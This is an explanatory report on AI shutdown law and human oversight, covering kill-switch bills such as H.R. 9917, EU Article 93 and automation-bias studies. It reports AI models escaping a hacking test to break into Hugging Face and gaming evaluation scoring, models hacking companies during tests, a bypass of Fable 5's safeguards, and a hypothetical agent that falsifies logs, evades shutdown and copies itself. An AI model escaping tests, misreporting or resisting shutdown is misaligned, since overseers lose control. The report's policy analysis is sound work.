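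California has the most detailed rules. Autonomous vehicle companies must respond to a call from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out. Clearing the area is often better than ordering vehicles to stop, because parked robotaxis would be in the way of firefighters responding to an emergency such as a gas leak.

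A later Californian law, SB 1246, lets local authorities fine companies up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 30-second and two-minute duties probably matter more, because 30 minutes is a long delay for an ambulance.

The state can also stop part of a service. In November 2026 the California DMV banned the robotaxi company Waymo from state freeways after recent incidents, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Because the ban covers only freeways, where a halt is most dangerous, passengers can still use the service on other roads.

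### Returning infrastructure to human operators

Operators can switch off an AI system that runs a waterworks without cutting off the water. If the software sets the pumps and the chlorine dose, they can disconnect it and run the equipment by hand, so the safe state is manual operation.

According to its title, the bill for Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would require shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The section that legislators enacted is weaker. It requires a deployer whose AI system controls such infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised frameworks, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The policy would presumably cover shutdown, but the section does not expressly require a shutdown switch.

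A model bill from ALEC, an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators, does require one. The deployer must be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer must also consider the disruption that a full shutdown could cause, and test a plan for running the facility without AI. The test is important because operators who have not set a chlorine dose by hand for five years may have forgotten how. A reasonable time would depend on the task, since a wrong dose may need correcting within minutes while a reservoir level can wait for hours.

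The rest of Montana's act restricts the state by requiring government limits on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. An official who wanted to shut down a company's AI system would therefore have to meet a demanding test. The act leaves control mostly with the deployer, which knows the plant best but loses money when the plant stops.

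### How many actions one person can approve

Suppose a retailer uses 20 AI agents to reorder stock, write to suppliers and pay invoices. Each agent takes an action every ten seconds, such as opening a file, changing a record or sending a message. In an eight-hour day, one agent takes 2,880 actions and all 20 take 57,600.

| Time per approval | Approvals by one person in eight hours | Share of all actions | People needed to approve everything |
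|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5,760 | 10% | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 0.4% | 240 |

These figures assume no breaks. An employee approving every action alone would have half a second for each, less than half the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial. If the agents had to wait for her approval and each review took 30 seconds, each agent would complete 48 actions a day instead of 2,880. Longer hours would not raise the share of actions she can check, because the agents would work longer too. That share equals the time between an agent's actions divided by the product of the number of agents and the time per review, so it shrinks as agents become faster or more numerous.

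The retailer could require approval only for irreversible actions. If one action in 200 is hard to undo, the reviewer has 288 to approve. This takes 2.4 hours at 30 seconds each, but 9.6 hours at two minutes each, so the retailer would need a second reviewer or a shorter list of actions that require approval. That list is hard to write. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails are harmless. Actions that are reversible one at a time can also do lasting damage together. A thousand mistaken €40 orders might each be returnable, yet the warehouse would be full and the company short of cash. The retailer should define the list by type of action, since an agent that judges for itself what is irreversible could make a mistake and skip the approval.

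Limits set beforehand deal with this accumulation. The retailer might restrict its agents to approved suppliers, €500 per order and €10,000 a day for the whole group, and deny them access to payroll. The payment system would then reject any order that exceeded a limit, so no one would have to react quickly. But limits restrict only what somebody thought to measure. The agents could stay within all of these and still spend €10,000 a day on umbrellas that won't sell during a drought.

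An automatic halt could pause all 20 agents if they place more than 50 orders in a minute, or if the supervisor's computer has not sent a confirmation for ten minutes. The second condition applies the building site's validation signal to software. A halt could leave a task half done, with the old delivery cancelled and the new one not yet arranged. Programmers already know how to reduce this risk by grouping steps so that either all take effect or none do.

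The stop itself could be modelled on the machinery standard. An emergency stop cuts power to the motors instead of relying on the controller to work correctly. A stop for agents would similarly revoke the passwords and access keys that let them act on other systems. A "category 0" stop would revoke everything at once, while a "category 1" stop would first give agents 30 seconds to finish or undo the current step. Once access is gone, neither depends on the agents' cooperation. However, the stop would also have to reach any agents at other companies already doing part of the work, much as the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires stop controls to halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous.

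A person on the loop could watch for problems that the limits miss, such as the umbrellas. If she notices a problem after three minutes, the agents will have taken 360 more actions. That is probably tolerable if the spending limits hold and the company keeps a good record of what to undo. At Knight's pace, the same delay would have allowed 267,000 trades. Experiments on human oversight can test whether she would notice at all.

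### What a stop "at any time" can mean

Under China's 2021 ethics norms, people may suspend an AI system at any time, and China's weapons paper sets the same condition for acceptable autonomous weapons. "At any time" could mean that a person may give the order at any moment, or that the system must stop the instant the order is given, which no train, aircraft or robot arm could do.

Older law generally uses the looser meaning. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop is always available, but the machine may brake before it loses power. German law lets the supervisor deactivate a car at any time, and the car must then find a safe place to stop. Such rules seem consistent with the promise, because the person's order always takes effect and she does not have to justify it first.

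By this standard, approval of irreversible actions is not a stop. The retailer's employee could refuse a payment, but the agents would carry on with everything else. Limits set beforehand are also not enough on their own, because a person who sets them on Monday has no way to act if she changes her mind on Wednesday. Automatic halts, like the circuit breakers in China's agent convention, don't give anyone the power to stop the system. A company that offered only these measures and claimed to meet the Chinese norms would be redefining the promise. If it also gave a person on the loop a control that always works, the claim would be fair, and the other measures would limit the damage before she used it.

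Some systems, such as a munition whose communications are jammed, cannot meet even the looser commitment. If the munition had to abort whenever it lost contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, whereas the Chinese norms contain no exceptions. An explicit exemption is better because regulators can then ask what protects people in place of a stop.

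A provider could also abuse the looser meaning by calling almost any delay a safe shutdown. A useful rule would therefore state what condition the system must reach, how quickly, and who may restart it. The time limit has to fit the system. Thirty minutes might be reasonable for handing control of a reservoir back to its operators, but at its average rate, Knight would have lost about $307 million in that time.

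## Government power to order the shutdown of frontier models

A hospital, a bank and a travel agency may all build their software on the same frontier model, but none of them can switch it off. Each can only stop using it, while the developer keeps serving everyone else. China's 2021 norms and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act work best when someone close to the system can reach its controls. The people who can halt a frontier model work for its developer or for the companies that supply its chips, buildings and network. Recent bills therefore require developers to be able to stop their models, and some let the state order them to do so. The bills give no such power to the model's users or to the people it might harm.

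### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, was the first major attempt to require a shutdown capability. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and operation, along with any modified versions the developer controlled. The developer's safety protocol would have had to describe when it would do this, and the developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers.

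People who publish open-weight models complained early on that they could not halt copies on other people's machines, so the bill limited its shutdown requirement to versions under the developer's control. It left the decision to shut down with the developer. The state's attorney general could sue a company that broke the rules, but no official could simply order a model offline.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to be able to shut a model down.

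### A shutdown through export law

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models offline without a shutdown law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

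This case shows that the scope of a shutdown depends on the company's technical controls as well as on the government's order. It also shows the drawback of using export controls, which were written for another purpose and have no procedure for deciding how dangerous a model is or when it may return to service.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write rules for the largest developers within 90 days, and would let it order them to restrict or shut down a model in an emergency.

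The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If renting one AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, that sum buys 40 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for about 12 weeks. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and fall outside the definition. DHS could correct for this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

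A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Here "it" could mean a single model or all of a company's large models. If DHS applied the revenue test to each model separately, no model would count in the year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The test makes sense only if DHS adds up a company's revenue from all its large models. Even then, a developer that used its models only internally would not be covered, however capable they were.

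A covered company must keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the trained model from producing any output
- end users' access to the model
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk
- shut the model down

Anthropic lacked the third ability in June. DHS must also consider, but does not have to require, graduated measures for when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. A company might slow the model down, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. DHS must also publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, which are due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules.

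The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.) There are four kinds of incident:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
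- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring or shutdown.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Companies must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Some supporters describe a broader power. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying the government could act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, a credible risk triggers only the graduated measures that DHS may ask companies to prepare.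 An order requires an incident, although concealment counts as one even if nobody has been hurt.

A company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the model's operating records and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer could therefore switch the model back on within hours, and investigators could study what went wrong, but somebody could also steal or misuse the weights. In the terms of China's norms, such a shutdown is closer to suspension than to termination. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model, so a company cannot tell from the text what it would have to fix first.

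The company must also notify users where practicable and confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order. DHS then checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. The bill does not expressly call for drills before an emergency, which matters because auditing a stop control is difficult even with time to prepare.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered refused. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company had a formal answer. A developer that earns $50 billion a year from its models would lose about $960 million in revenue in that time. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the bill does not bar that court from pausing the order.

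Breaking the rules can cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so either maximum penalty would exceed that revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay $20 million a day than to obey. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

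### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. A GPT model and an unreleased one together escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Lieu's office says the bill addresses both this incident and the trouble with Anthropic's models in June. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in testing and concerns systems offered to third parties, whereas the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

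| Part of the bill | The break-in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System trained with over $100 million of computing | OpenAI models, one of them unreleased | Probably met; this definition does not require release |
| Company that offers the system to others and earned $500 million from it | OpenAI sold access to GPT models, but the unreleased model had no customers | Met if DHS counts OpenAI's products together; doubtful for the unreleased model alone |
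| Incident outside structured testing | Began in a test and ended at another company | Doubtful |
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | Public accounts centre on the escape, not on a refused shutdown | Probably not met |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | A breach of a software platform, with no such toll reported | Probably not met |
| Concealment from monitoring | Possible, depending on what the records show | Unclear |
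| Pursuit of an unintended goal | Hacking was the task, but Hugging Face was not the intended target | Arguable, but the definition has its own exclusion for testing |

The best argument that the bill applies is that the test had in practice ended once the models got out. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running when the models broke into Hugging Face.

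Whether the models pursued a goal OpenAI did not intend is just as uncertain. OpenAI had prompted them to attempt advanced attacks, so it could argue that they did what it intended, but in the wrong place. The evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI presumably did not intend that goal, which supports the case for coverage.

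The poor fit is probably due to timing. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters are very unlikely to have had it in mind. The bill doesn't clearly fit the June case either. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but a person bypassing a safeguard is different from a model that hides something or pursues its own goal. Without deaths or large losses, DHS might have had no incident to base an order on.

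Exempting testing makes sense because developers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and they would have a reason to test less if every success triggered a federal report and a possible shutdown. But the exemption now matters a great deal. According to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing, and Lieu cites such hacks as a reason to pass the bill quickly. A narrower exemption could cover only effects that stay inside the test environment. A model that resisted shutdown in a sealed laboratory would still be exempt, but the break-in would lose the exemption once it reached Hugging Face.

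### The Senate bill and Representative Kean's bill

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a shutdown switch for any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill, most likely S. 5417, by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI first, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

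On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name (Targeted News Service). It too would require developers to install an emergency kill switch.

The choice between Kennedy's approach and Lieu's depends on whether a willing developer lacking the means to shut down its model seems more likely than a developer refusing to do so. Kennedy's approach works in the first case, and Lieu's also covers the second. A developer usually knows sooner than a government department that its model is misbehaving, and can act without writing an order. But it loses money by stopping and may persuade itself that the problem is small.

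None of the three bills has become law. H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, though members can reintroduce them. Lieu will have more influence in the new Congress because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House. He also plans to publish a separate bill on AI testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

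Members of both parties had expected little progress when the Associated Press asked them in September. Democratic Senator Mark Warner said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senate negotiators have also discussed letting the federal government block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model's release avoids the disruption of a shutdown because no one depends on the model yet. However, it would not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, where an unreleased model caused the damage.

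### European, British and local measures

The European Commission already has a binding power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can evaluate the model first, and may open a dialogue in which the provider offers commitments instead. The Act calls the measure a "request", but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores one. The maximum fine for a large company is again 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Penalties under H.R. 9917 would reach $1.5 billion after 75 days.

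Article 93 comes from product safety law, and withdrawing a model under it resembles withdrawing a faulty appliance. The Commission does not have to show that the model has caused an incident. But withdrawal applies to the European market, so the provider could keep running the model for American customers and its own staff. The article also has no equivalent of the American bill's duty to maintain four technical abilities. A regulator that asks for a withdrawal may therefore find that the provider cannot separate European users from the rest, as Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals in June.

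In Britain, an amendment proposed in Parliament concerned the shutdown of data centres. The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) objects that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems created in the United States. That is a fair point about the limits of a national switch, but it doesn't show that the switch would be useless. A dangerous system may run in a British data centre whoever trained it, and the British government would be best placed to gain access to it.

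On 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, issued executive order N-9-26 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. Recommendations followed on 18 November. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but imposing a new duty on private developers would normally require a statute, so the legislature would have to revisit the question it debated in 2024. New York City also has a proposal, although a city has the most power over the systems it buys for itself.

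Congress could also block state rules on frontier AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would prevent states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may strengthen.

| Text | Who must be able to stop the model | Who decides to stop it | Status in early December 2026 |
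|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developer; operators of large computing clusters | Developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| H.R. 9917 (Lieu and Moran) | Developer or operator above the thresholds | Company, or DHS after an incident | In committee |
| Kennedy's bill | Developer | Company | Blocked on 16 September |
| Kean's bill | Developer | Unspecified in its announcement | Introduced on 24 September |
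| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No specific duty | European Commission, for the EU market | In force, with fines since August |
| California order N-9-26 | No binding duty on developers | Undecided | Recommendations issued |

### The levels at which a shutdown can act

A shutdown order has to specify what to switch off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Georgetown research centre CSET, points out that a stop can act at many levels, from the hardware to the software through which an AI system takes actions. Whoever has technical control at a given level may not be the model's developer or owner. A stop can be narrow or broad at every level. The table applies this scheme to the five levels that matter most for a frontier model.

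| Level | Who can act | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Owner or operator of the hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip running the model |
| Data centre | Operator of the building | Switch off one customer's servers | Cut power to the whole site |
| Network | Internet carriers, data-centre operators | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses |
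| Model access | Developer or cloud company | Suspend one account | Close access for all customers |
| Agent software | Company running the agent | Block one tool | Revoke all the agent's passwords and keys |

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents require different shutdown measures. If a criminal is using a commercial model to write malware, the developer can suspend the account or block the criminal's address without other customers noticing. If an agent has escaped from its test environment without its operator's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures at once. They have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. This takes time, which is a reason to work out the contacts beforehand.

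The four abilities in H.R. 9917 mostly concern model access and the developer's own servers. This is a sensible place to start, because the developer can identify accounts and does not have to cut power to a building full of other companies' computers. But control at this level can fail, as in an example from the white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented computers. The agent gains unauthorised access to hundreds of organisations, creates passwords that nobody has listed, and sends the firm false logs. The developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on.

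H.R. 9917 would be hard to apply in this case. The firm is probably too small to meet the revenue test, so DHS could not send it an order. The developer is large enough to receive an order but cannot carry it out. Someone would have to stop the agent at the data centre or the network instead. A data-centre operator can switch off the right servers voluntarily, but if it refuses, the government needs a court order. To cut off the network, officials would have to reach every carrier that serves the site, because one missed route would leave the agent connected.

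Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly, although doing so seems the surest way to shut down a model. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Officials would also have to know which building to cut off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could operate from many smaller and less conspicuous sites. If it can copy itself to new computers faster than officials can find it, cutting the power will probably fail. Colgan and colleagues conclude that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

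A shutdown control is most likely to work if the model cannot access it. A control that depends on the developer's ordinary passwords fails if the AI has changed them. Disconnecting chips by hand is slower and less precise but needs no password. H.R. 9917 does not specify the level at which a company must be able to stop a model, so DHS could require more than one in its rules.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

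Open-weight models are the hardest to cover with a shutdown law. An order to the developer does not affect copies that other people run, and those people can remove any built-in shutdown switch. A law that covered these models would in effect require developers to guarantee a shutdown they cannot carry out, so they could comply only by not publishing the weights.

Lieu concedes most of this. His office says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he has not ruled out including them in an alert system later. He calls them "a difficult problem" and argues for acting first on closed models because those are already hacking other companies. This is reasonable, but it leaves a gap that will widen as open models become more capable. DHS could narrow the gap under the bill, which requires it to consider how developers release their weights when it updates its definitions.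 It could at least cover companies that run open-weight models as a paid service. Such a company could shut down its own copy, but a customer with enough hardware could download another.

Shutting down a model also stops everything built on it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under H.R. 9917 they would not, because such software rarely earns $500 million. But the software may run on a model that does, and an order to shut down that model would disable the software too. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about whether businesses could keep operating after an order, and TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* treats the bill as a risk that companies buying AI should plan for. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It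 will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, argues that a switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. They consider the scenarios behind the bill science fiction.

An ambulance service might use a frontier model to help sort emergency calls. If DHS shut the model down at six in the evening, calls might wait longer during the busiest hours, and someone could die because of the delay. The bill's sponsors say the response would match the severity of the incident. DHS could order a slowdown, or cut off one group of users and leave the ambulance service connected. It must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. Switching to an earlier version of the model could help if that version does not have the same fault. But the bill does not require the ambulance service to keep a manual procedure ready, so the service might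 have no safe fallback even if DHS chose its order carefully.

A government could also abuse a power to shut down a company's main product. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Hall writes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts have not agreed on who should make the decision either.

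In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over contract terms. A government in such a dispute could look for a covered incident to justify a shutdown order, and the definitions make one easy to find. Concealment and the pursuit of an unintended goal count even if they cause no harm. Read literally, these categories might include a coding assistant that deleted a failing test so that its program would appear to work.

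The bill requires an order to be proportionate, requires the Secretary to consult two other senior officials and report to Congress, and lets the company go to court. But all three officials work for the same president, and outside review comes only after the model is offline. Requiring a judge's approval for an order to last beyond two or three days would still let the government act quickly, while making it harder to punish a company for political reasons. A harm threshold for every kind of incident would be another check, but it would prevent DHS from acting on a model that was sabotaging its own shutdown until people had died.

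The industry usually complains that such rules would slow American developers down. Lieu compares the bill to crash tests for cars and says it does not affect how companies build their models, only whether they can stop a finished model that turns out to be dangerous. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, expects developers with good controls to release products faster because customers will trust them with riskier work. His prediction is plausible for the technical abilities, which cost little compared with training. It is less plausible for the emergency power, since a hospital might hesitate to depend on a model that an official can switch off.

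Shutdown orders could be hard to enforce against foreign developers. H.R. 9917 does not limit its definition of a covered company to American firms, so a Chinese developer that sold access to a large model and earned enough would qualify. DHS could order it to stop, but the servers might be in Shenzhen, and the bill permits investigations abroad only where applicable law allows. Officials could ask American carriers to block the service, but the bill gives them no power to order this, because carrying the traffic does not make a carrier a covered company. If the model is open-weight, as many leading Chinese models are, blocking its developer would not affect copies already running in the United States.

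## Whether people who oversee AI exercise control

A law can give an official the power to shut down a frontier model, or a recruiter the power to override a ranking, but it cannot ensure that either recognizes when to use it. Nearly every text on human control is based on the assumption that people with the authority to overrule or stop a system will do so when they should and otherwise leave it alone. Researchers have tested this assumption on radiologists, judges, recruiters, army cadets and programmers. The results are mostly discouraging, partly because overseers both accept bad advice and reject good advice.

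### Green's review of oversight policies

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 relied on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with experiments on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the policies require. They follow wrong recommendations, override right ones and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Part of the difficulty is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

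Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court knew of the program's possible errors and biases but relied on judges' discretion to disregard its scores. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's concerns about error and bias still apply.

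Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After a false facial recognition match led to a man's arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

This argument is most convincing where an agency would be unwilling to use the algorithm without a person checking it. It is weaker where the system would be acceptable alone and the reviewer is an extra precaution. Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

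### Recruiters and lenders

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's research centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals stop an AI system from discriminating. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose between two applicants for a job or loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had done.

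About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" program that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair program favoured neither sex, and those who used the discriminatory program favoured men. Even when a program rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although always following the program would have earned most of them more money. The program's bias therefore affected the results even though the professionals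 rejected much of its advice, so frequent overrides are poor evidence that people are in control.

These overseers could see the applicants' details and had full authority to decide, which is much of what the legal tests of human involvement require. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This is awkward for the Commission, which had proposed the AI Act's oversight duty partly to protect fundamental rights. However, the overseers were choosing who would be good at sums, which is very different from hiring a colleague.

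### Radiologists

Medical training might be expected to protect an overseer better. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
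|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced doctors did better, but wrong suggestions still misled the best-performing group more than half the time. The experiment measures how much a wrong suggestion sways a doctor, but it does not show how many patients such suggestions harm, because the researchers chose the error rate themselves.

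*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a newer study, found a similar pattern, though experience protected readers more. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each group supplied only 30 readings per condition, so the result for very experienced readers is encouraging but tentative.

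Warnings do not seem to stop people from following incorrect AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a simulated military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

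Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, though. Many participants had good reason to want help, because the average participant identified just over half of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

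*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier survey, found that future officers followed wrong AI advice less often than the public. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from that survey. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% for trials in which the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

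Although the cadets were harder to mislead, they were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it deserves trust, though some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts receive a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment soon after an arrest. It uses a person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula then turns the score into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail.

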